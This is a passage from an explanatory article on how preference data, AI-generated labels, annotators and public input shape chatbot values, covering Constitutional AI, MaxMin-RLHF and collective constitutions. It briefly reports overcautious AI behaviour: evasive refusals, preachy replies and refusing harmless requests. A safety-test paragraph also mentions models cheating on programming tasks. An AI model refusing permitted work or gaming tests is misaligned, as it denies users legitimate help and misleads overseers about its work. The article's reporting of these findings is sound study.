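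The researchers then varied the amount of data from 13,000 to 106,000 pairs. The gap between Llama and Gemma shrank as the number of pairs grew, and it took roughly 100,000 to mitigate it. Using one dataset or the other made little difference. But in reward models built on Qwen, a Chinese model family that leans even more towards communion than Gemma, the gap remained after 100,000 pairs.

By comparison, OpenAI's summarisation project collected nearly 65,000 choices. Companies can now afford far more, but more data may not be enough, since another team's reward models still showed a large gap after training on more than 630,000 pairs. That team's method was designed to preserve the language model's ability to write text, and it may also have preserved the model's leanings.

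The figure of 100,000 is a rough guide at best. It comes from tests of models with two or three billion parameters, using one pair of values and one-word answers. Christian and colleagues warn that correcting several values at once might take more data. They cite earlier work in which longer answers showed similar patterns, but we still can't tell from a preference for the word "freedom" how a reward model would score two drafts of a letter.

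The starting models in the controlled test were also not strictly base models, because Meta and Google had already trained them to follow instructions. Earlier annotators and guidelines could therefore have contributed to the difference between them. But the versions trained only on text show the same split, so that text is the likelier source.

A leaning inherited from the base model might also explain why Fulay and colleagues' reward models leaned left after training only on true and false statements. Christian and colleagues mention that finding but didn't test political statements.

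### When do a chatbot's values take shape?

The starting model also affects finished chatbots. In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a chatbot with each combination of two starting models (Qwen and Llama), two preference datasets and two training methods. They tested all eight chatbots on awkward social situations. In one situation, someone who knows a lot about baking tastes a friend's cake, privately gives it one star out of five, and has to choose among eight phrases such as "not amazing".

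The researchers used these choices to estimate how much weight each chatbot gave to being informative, being kind and appearing to care about either. The weights changed most in the first quarter of preference training. Qwen stayed more informative than Llama whichever dataset the researchers used.

The datasets still had an effect. Models trained on Anthropic's human-labelled data put more weight on kindness, and models trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset with AI labels, put more on information. This difference may come from the datasets' priorities rather than from who labelled them, because UltraFeedback's designers aimed for truthfulness and instruction-following, while Anthropic's data emphasises harmlessness. On one measure, the starting model also mattered less than the general result suggests. When the researchers trained all the chatbots with a single reward model, the chatbots came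 to project a similar balance between information and kindness.

Supervised fine-tuning may influence a chatbot's opinions more than the preference training that follows. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed four Llama and Qwen base models through both stages. They asked the models 550 questions from PRISM on 11 topics, such as whether to stop immigration, and had GPT-4o classify the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed. Two of the researchers checked 100 of its classifications and agreed with 92%.

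The choice of example answers made a large difference. Training a small Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, raised its share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 percentage points, almost all of it in the first tenth of training. Training the same model on Alpaca, a set of examples written by a language model, raised the share of neutral answers by one point and of supportive answers by 15. These shifts matched the data, since about 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca examples were supportive. Neither dataset's creators had set out to teach opinions.

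Bhatia and colleagues then applied three methods of preference training and report minimal changes. Their own figures for UltraFeedback are more mixed. The table shows the change in supportive answers, in percentage points:

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +5 | +7 | +11 |
| Immigration | +11 | +2 | +18 |
| Climate change | +20 | +1 | +27 |

The 27-point rise on climate change is larger than the 15-point shift Alpaca produced on immigration, so it is not minimal. The claim that preference training does little holds better for some methods and topics than for others.

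Where it did have little effect, this was partly because the preferred and rejected answers in both UltraFeedback and Anthropic's data usually took much the same stance and differed in length, tone or style.

To test this explanation, the researchers generated pairs of answers with opposite stances for 9,453 prompts. Training directly on these pairs with DPO raised the small Llama model's support for immigration by 53 points when the labels favoured support, but moved the model only partway towards opposition when they favoured opposition. PPO still changed almost nothing, apparently because it penalises drifting from the starting model. Weakening that penalty allowed larger shifts.

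Similar evidence comes from much larger models. For an informal 2026 report, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only supervised fine-tuning, then compared them with the released models. The two sets behaved very similarly on tests for behaviors including refusing harmless requests, answering dangerous ones and cheating on programming tasks. The team warns against assuming the same of other companies' models. Because these were safety tests, preference training could still account for much of Gemini's tone and style.

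If fine-tuning sets most of a chatbot's opinions, the people who write or select the example answers influence those opinions more than the people who compare answers. The examples often come from an older chatbot, so annotators who taught GPT-3.5 to stay neutral could influence a Llama model that a different company fine-tunes years later on GPT-3.5's answers in WildChat.

### How a language model labels a preference pair

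Anthropic's researchers set out an influential method of AI feedback in 2022. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, started with a chatbot that human feedback had made helpful but not harmless. They then trained a harmless one as follows:

1. They gathered 182,831 prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. People had written 42,496 of them, and a language model wrote the rest.
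2. The helpful chatbot answered each prompt. Following a principle drawn at random from a list of 16, it criticised its own answer and rewrote it, four times in all.
3. The researchers fine-tuned a base model on the rewritten answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones.
4. The fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt. A second model received both answers, along with one of 16 principles for comparing them, and gave a probability to each being better.
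5. The researchers trained a reward model on these AI labels and on 135,296 human choices about helpfulness, then used it to train the chatbot.

Language models therefore supplied 57% of the comparisons, covering everything about harm and nothing about helpfulness.

An AI label can hold more information than a human annotator's click. If the judging model gives answer A a 70% chance of being better, the reward model can learn from that one label to score A 0.85 higher than the other answer. A company would need clicks from many annotators to get the same information. But when the judging model reasoned in writing first, its probabilities bunched near 0% and 100%, and the resulting chatbots gave more extreme answers. The researchers got better results by forcing all of these probabilities into the range from 40% to 60%. A 99% label implies a score gap of 4.6 and a 60% label a gap of only 0.4,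 so this adjustment by a few engineers greatly weakened every strong preference in the data.

The written principles serve as guidelines and leave similar room for interpretation. Under one principle, the judging model is to choose what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to say. An annotator in Manila and one in Boston might picture different people. A language model applies whatever idea of politeness it learned from its training text and any later feedback.

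Instructions affect the labels a model writes, as they do those of human annotators, but developers can change these instructions far more cheaply than they can retrain annotators. Chatbots that Bai and colleagues trained for too long became preachy and added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". The researchers rewrote some of the principles to discourage overreaction and generated new labels, after which the answers seemed to improve.

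Crowdworkers found the chatbots trained on AI labels more harmless than one trained on human labels about harm, but the comparison was not quite fair to the human labels. Anthropic had collected those under instructions that led annotators to reward evasive replies such as "I can't answer that". For the new tests, it told crowdworkers that if two replies were equally harmless, they should prefer one that explained its objection. Part of the AI labels' advantage may therefore come from better instructions.

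Anthropic went further in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023) and found that a single principle, "do what's best for humanity", was largely enough to produce a relatively harmless chatbot. Because the instruction is so short, nearly all the detail has to come from what the judging model has already learned about what is good for people.

### How much preference data is still human?

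For some openly documented models, people label very little of the preference data. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of small models from the company Liquid AI. Its engineers started with about a million conversations from public and private datasets. For each one, the model being trained wrote five new answers, and a jury of language models scored these together with the existing answers. The highest-scoring answer became the preferred one and the lowest-scoring became the rejected one. After filtering, about 700,000 conversations remained.

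Some of the original datasets already contained preference pairs, which humans may have labeled. The jury judged both answers from each such pair alongside the five new ones, so an annotator's earlier choice remained only if the jury agreed with it. The developers of OLMo 3 used a judging model for only half of their pairs.

Anthropic reveals less about its own mixture. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, the company still hires workers through data platforms for "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), a disclosure for the European market, lists preference data, synthetic data, thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from users, and data from employees' use of internal models. Neither document says what share of the preference labels came from people or which countries those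 people lived in.

Anthropic also confirmed in January 2026 that Claude does some of this work. It wrote that Claude uses its constitution, a long document on the values and behaviour the company wants, to create several kinds of training data. These include example answers and "rankings of possible responses", which can help train later versions of Claude.

Anthropic therefore still used both people and AI in 2026, but we don't know in what proportion. The proportion would also be hard to interpret without knowing which questions each group handled. In Constitutional AI, for example, people supplied 43% of the labels but none of the labels about harm.

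### The human judgment behind AI labels

Anthropic's researchers wrote the original 16 principles in what they called a "fairly ad hoc" way, and said that a wider group should develop future ones. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) names two lead authors, three other people at Anthropic, "several Claude models" and many further contributors. Outside experts gave feedback. A few people at one company therefore probably influence Claude's values more directly than any single annotator does, although members of the public have helped write principles in other projects.

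The people who write the prompts also have some influence, because they decide which harms come up. The human-written prompts for Constitutional AI came mostly from an earlier project in which crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful answers. Everyone who answered that project's survey lived in the United States, so a topic offensive mainly in Indonesia might never have appeared.

Annotators can also affect AI labels if they helped train the model that does the judging. For its simplest labels, Anthropic used a model trained only on text, without preference annotators. When it wanted the judge to reason in writing, it used the helpful chatbot, which annotators had helped train, so their choices about helpfulness could affect labels about harm. Starling's labels came from GPT-4, so the people who trained GPT-4 may have influenced Starling without seeing its answers.

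A single judging model can spread a quirk further than any one annotator. If one annotator in 40 always rejects exclamation marks, the labels hardly change. But if a judging model with the same quirk supplies 60% of the labels and the annotators who supply the rest have no preference, drafts without exclamation marks beat drafts with them 80% of the time, and the ideal chatbot at β = 0.1 almost never uses one. A jury of several models, like the one for LFM2, dilutes a quirk only if the other models don't share it. The 21 models in the Meta study all leaned the same way in English, so a jury may not help much with values.

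AI labels also change how much it matters where a company recruits. Suppose a judging model supplies 60% of the labels on one type of pair and annotators supply the rest. Annotators in one country choose answer A 50% of the time, and those in another choose it 70% of the time:

| Judging model chooses A | A's share with the first country | A's share with the second | Ideal chatbot gives A, β = 0.1 |
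|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 74% | 82% | over 99.99% with either |
| 50% | 50% | 58% | 50% or 96% |

In both rows, the 20-point difference between countries shrinks to 8 points in the combined labels. That remaining difference has no practical effect on the ideal chatbot when the judging model strongly prefers A, but the annotators still decide the outcome when the judging model has no preference.

### Annotators who use chatbots

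Some labels that companies record as human may come from a chatbot. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West paid workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk to summarise medical abstracts. They recorded keystrokes to see who pasted in text, and trained a program to recognise summaries written by ChatGPT. They estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model.

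The experiment involved only a few dozen people. Because writing a summary takes much more effort than choosing between two answers, the experiment is better evidence about example answers for fine-tuning than about preference pairs. But comparing two long answers carefully also takes time, and annotators paid per task have a reason to paste both into a chatbot and ask which is better.

If annotators in different countries consulted the same chatbot, their labels would make the countries look more alike than they are. Choosing labels at random has the same effect.

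Common quality checks might not catch annotators who rely on chatbots. Those who use the same chatbot will tend to agree with each other, and they should do well on test pairs that a reward model has selected. A company that dismisses annotators for disagreeing with the rest could keep those who use chatbots and lose some who make their own choices.

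## Can developers choose whose judgment counts?

Developers can choose whose judgment counts, and in small experiments their choice changed which comments a filter classified as toxic and how biased a chatbot was. In every experiment, though, the company or the researchers decided whom to ask and what to do with the answers.

### Recruiting a more representative team

The simplest remedy is to recruit annotators who match the people a chatbot serves. PRISM and Community Alignment contain labels from people in many countries, but no published study appears to have compared a chatbot trained on labels from a representative group with one trained on labels from an ordinary group. The closest evidence is the experiment by Ali's team, in which replacing men's ratings with women's lowered toxicity by 0.035 on a scale from 0 to 1.

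A representative team of annotators would not automatically produce a representative chatbot. If 60% of a population prefers answer A and the annotators match that population perfectly, the ideal chatbot at β = 0.1 still gives A 98% of the time. Better recruitment can make the chatbot favor the majority's answer, but the other 40% still almost never get the answer they prefer.

In *Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?*, Barman, Lohse and de Regt argue for more varied annotators but think a panel that represents the whole world is hardly feasible. They say developers would have to choose which traits to represent, such as age, religion, class and nationality, and decide whether to exclude openly sexist or racist views. They suggest slightly over-representing marginalised groups and measuring whether the chatbot's answers change. Feedback from ordinary users widens the pool, but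 Barman and colleagues suspect that the people who use chatbots and bother to rate them are younger and better educated than most.

### Separate reward models for separate groups

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) keep a reward model for each group and train the chatbot to do as well as possible by whichever group is worst off. They don't need to know in advance who belongs to which group. Their algorithm assigns each annotator to the reward model that best predicts that person's choices, retrains each model on its own annotators' labels, and repeats until the assignments settle. During reinforcement learning, it checks which group's average score is lowest and adjusts the chatbot to raise that score.

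In the earlier example of pooling, group A chooses answer X over Y 90% of the time, group B chooses X 20% of the time, and the ideal chatbot gives X 99% of the time because group A supplies 60% of the labels. With separate reward models, the chatbot could give X and Y equally often, because giving either answer more often would leave one group worse off. A group with 1% of the annotators would then have as much influence as one with 99%.

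The even split depends on where developers set the zero point for each group's scores. The labels don't determine this, because preference pairs fix only the gaps between scores. Developers need a common zero point before they can say which group is worse off. The even split comes from setting each group's average score for the two answers to zero. If developers instead set the score of each group's less preferred answer to zero, the ideal chatbot gives X only 39% of the time.

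Chakraborty and colleagues tested the method on simulated people. GPT-4 played annotators from two groups with different preferences, and the researchers first trained a single reward model on everyone's labels:

| Majority annotators per minority annotator | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

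The single model did worse than guessing for the minority even when the minority made up a third of the annotators. The drop would probably be much smaller with annotators from real countries, because they agree on most pairs.

The researchers then trained versions of Tulu 2, an open chatbot, and had GPT-4 judge whether each group would prefer the new answers to the original ones. On one dataset, the version trained with a 10-to-1 majority won 55% of comparisons for the majority and 45% for the minority, while MaxMin won 57.5% and 60%. MaxMin seems to have learned from equal numbers of both groups, so the fairer comparison is with the version whose single reward model was also trained on equal numbers, which won 56% and 52%. With only 50 test prompts, each figure could be off by more than ten points, although the minority did best under MaxMin on all three datasets. *MPO* (2025), which proposes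 an alternative that needs less compute, says that balancing competing goals makes MaxMin's training unstable and that training several reward models takes a lot of compute.

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the developer choose directly whose judgment counts. Its model, trained on 107,620 social media comments that five people each rated for toxicity, predicts how any of 17,280 annotators would rate a new comment. The developer specifies a jury of 12, such as six women and six men. The software draws matching annotators, predicts their ratings and combines those ratings into a verdict. It can also find the smallest change in the jury that would reverse the verdict.

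When 18 moderators of online communities composed juries, they gave non-white people 2.9 times the representation they had in the dataset, and non-binary people 31.5 times. These juries changed 14% of the verdicts. This is good evidence that the choice of judges matters for a toxicity filter, but nobody trained a chatbot on the verdicts. The jurors' votes were also predicted from annotators' old labels, so the annotators themselves had no chance to consider each case or object.

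### Asking the public to write the rules

Developers can ask the public to write the rules without changing who the annotators are. Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project did this with 1,002 American adults (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024, *Collective Constitutional AI*). The sample matched the US population by age, gender, income and region, but excluded people who had never read about or discussed generative AI.

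Participants cast 38,252 votes on statements about how a chatbot should behave, and could add their own statements. The researchers kept 275 statements after removing duplicates, hateful statements and demands that training couldn't meet, such as reporting illegal activity.

They sorted voters into two groups by their voting patterns and multiplied the groups' rates of agreement, rather than keeping the statements with the most votes. A statement needed a product of about 0.723 to enter the constitution. A statement backed by 95% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller one would have about 76% support overall, but it would fail because its product would be only 0.38. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule. The formula protects the smaller group as a whole, but not people whose views are in the minority in both groups.

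The researchers trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same, including the human feedback about helpfulness. The two constitutions shared about half their ideas. The public one put more weight on impartiality and on accessibility for people with disabilities.

| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 72.3% | 72.4% |
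| School mathematics | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, Elo rating | 6 | 8 |
| Harm, Elo rating | 0 | 22 |

The public model showed less social bias than the other model on all nine dimensions tested, with a comparatively large improvement on disability. It explained why scientists accept that the moon landing was real, while the other model refused to answer. But even though it used the public's rules, it was 2 to 3 percentage points less similar to Americans of every political leaning, probably because it declined more often to give political opinions.

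The harm rating is hard to interpret. A 22-point Elo difference means one model would win about 53% of comparisons. The paper also calls the measure "harmfulness" in one place and "harmlessness" in another, so it's unclear which model the raters found safer.

The study didn't measure how closely either model followed its constitution, a gap that *C3AI* (2025), a later study of how to write such constitutions, also points out. Huang and colleagues also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. If the public votes for both free speech and avoiding offence, the vote doesn't determine which should take priority.

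For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI recruited a more international group of about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, including Mexico, South Africa, India and Kenya. Each person ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people's values differ. OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave. The participants agreed with the model about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

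About a third of the participants lived in the United States, and the other countries averaged about 37 participants each. Everyone had to read English. The 80% figure also depends on how one model interpreted the Model Spec, and OpenAI acknowledges that training on human preferences had probably influenced that interpretation.

OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes. After an internal review, it adopted some, deferred others and set aside the rest for reasons of principle or feasibility. Some caution is reasonable, because a person judging one political message can't see the risk of mass manipulation. Still, participants only advised OpenAI, which didn't show them the final proposals or report whether any model's behaviour changed. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes collective alignment as a continuing way to collect public feedback.

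*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) used the same project to record why people preferred an answer. Participants rated and wrote criteria, producing about 15,000 usable ones for 986 prompts. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was to avoid religious commentary unless the user asked for it, and another was to include relevant Islamic context.

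In a follow-up with 982 people, 297 of them new to the project, participants preferred the answer that better met the criteria a little over 60% of the time. The researchers then scored GPT-5 models, which generally met about two of the four main criteria for a prompt. Developers can use these scores to see where their models depart from what participants wanted, but Hitzig and colleagues did not train a model to close the gap. Their short list of criteria also favours the dominant views in the group.

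### Adapting to each user

A developer could avoid choosing one group's judgment by giving each user a different chatbot. OpenAI says no single set of behaviours will suit everyone and offers custom personalities, but it also says the defaults remain powerful.

The jury experiment suggests that adapting to individuals would work better than adapting to their demographic groups. A standard model with no information about the annotator predicted toxicity ratings with an average error of 0.90 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Adding information about the annotator's groups, such as gender, race and political affiliation, reduced the error to 0.81. Adding the individual's own ratings reduced it further to 0.61, so groups accounted for less than a third of the improvement. A chatbot that assumed a Kenyan user wanted "Kenyan" answers would probably often be wrong. However, Gordon and colleagues had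 at least 20 ratings from each annotator, while a chatbot would have none from a new user.

Personalisation also doesn't help when an answer affects someone other than the user. In one CoVal prompt, a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead asks how to avoid hiring them without being sued. An answer tailored to the manager would harm the applicants, who have no say in it, so developers still have to decide which answers the model shouldn't give any user.

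### Should annotators' own values count?

Coyne distinguishes three roles an annotator might have. Annotators can extend the company's judgment to cases its staff have no time to consider. They can supply evidence about facts or about what a community finds offensive. Or they can have authority, so that the company has a reason to follow their decision even when it disagrees.

One argument for treating annotators as an extension of the company is that the company is responsible for its chatbot. It chooses to sell the chatbot, and its reputation depends on how the chatbot talks. If the chatbot causes harm, the company should not be able to blame a contractor's taste. Coyne warns of "responsibility laundering", in which a company advertises its annotators' independent judgment while keeping most of the control. Another argument is that written rules are open to criticism. *Alignment as Jurisprudence*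 notes that the public can read and debate explicit principles much more easily than a mass of crowdworkers' choices.

Barman and colleagues reply that no set of rules covers every case. Someone has to decide what a rule means when a prompt doesn't resemble its examples, and people's experience affects what they notice. They give the example of primatology, where researchers credited males with shaping social hierarchies and overlooked the active role of females until more women entered the field. A team in California might likewise miss a harm that someone in Nairobi would recognise immediately. If annotators follow the team's guidelines exactly, their agreement looks like a neutral finding but reflects the standard of the people who wrote the guidelines.

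A defender of company rules can accept most of this. The company could hire people in Nairobi to identify harms that its guidelines miss, add them and publish the revised guidelines. It could also tell annotators to judge offensiveness by the standards of the user's community. The company would gain local knowledge and remain answerable for how it used that knowledge.

But the company would still decide whose knowledge to ask for and when to ignore it. Hiring annotators in a country doesn't give its people a say when the guidelines come from elsewhere. OpenAI hired Filipinos and Bangladeshis for InstructGPT, but it screened candidates for agreement with its researchers and gave them its own instructions. Coyne calls it flatly inconsistent to treat annotators as representatives of the public while selecting them for agreement with the company and overruling them when they differ.

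This point also counts against letting annotators follow their own values. Four Filipino contractors have no authority to speak for the Philippines, even if the guidelines let them use their own judgment. Coyne argues that annotators gain authority only if they are a random or representative group and the company agrees to be bound by their decisions. Anthropic's 2023 project came closer to this than OpenAI's because a formula chose among the public's statements, but the researchers still designed the formula and screened the statements. Barman and colleagues want a varied panel to write the guidelines and to judge whether an annotator who departs from them has made a mistake or holds a value nobody had considered.

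Coyne proposes dividing the work by type of question:

| Question | Whose judgment should count |
|---|---|
| Should the chatbot sound excited or neutral? | The company's |
| Is this medicine dose correct? | That of people with relevant knowledge |
| Is it offensive to repeat a word from a song? | The community's |
| Should the chatbot take a side in a political controversy? | That of a representative public body |

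Varying the annotators' role by question is more convincing than giving them the same role on every question. Under the argument from responsibility, a company must answer for a wrong dose, for example, but its staff may not know the right one. But one answer can raise several of these questions at once. A reply about abortion law has a tone, states facts, may offend and may take a side, and somebody has to decide how much each matters. Coyne does not resolve that problem.

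### What disclosure would let outsiders check

Publishing the guidelines would let researchers measure the instruction effect with their own annotators. They could also check whether a company that claims to rely on annotators' independent judgment actually tells them what to prefer. The Model Spec only partly serves this purpose, because a document about how a chatbot should behave can differ from the instructions annotators receive.

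A list of annotators' countries would be useful only if it included the number of accepted labels from each, since a team from 40 countries could still get 90% of its labels from one. Outsiders would also need to know how the company screened applicants and how many from each country passed.

A single agreement rate would reveal little about disagreement between countries. Suppose two countries supply equal numbers of annotators, and 90% of those in one country and 10% of those in the other choose answer A. Two randomly chosen annotators would agree half the time, as they would if everyone chose at random. But two annotators from the same country would agree 82% of the time, and two from different countries only 18%. To show this difference, companies would have to publish agreement rates within and between countries, or the individual labels for each pair of answers. They would need to combine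 the smallest groups, because listing a country with only one annotator would identify that person.

Current law requires much less. The European Union's AI Act makes developers of general-purpose models publish a summary of their training content, but Anthropic's summary leaves out where its annotators live. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to describe their training datasets, including the types of labels. China's 2023 measures on generative AI require clear labelling rules and annotator training, and regulators can demand an explanation of the rules. None of these laws requires a company to publish its annotation guidelines, its annotators' countries or how often the annotators disagree.
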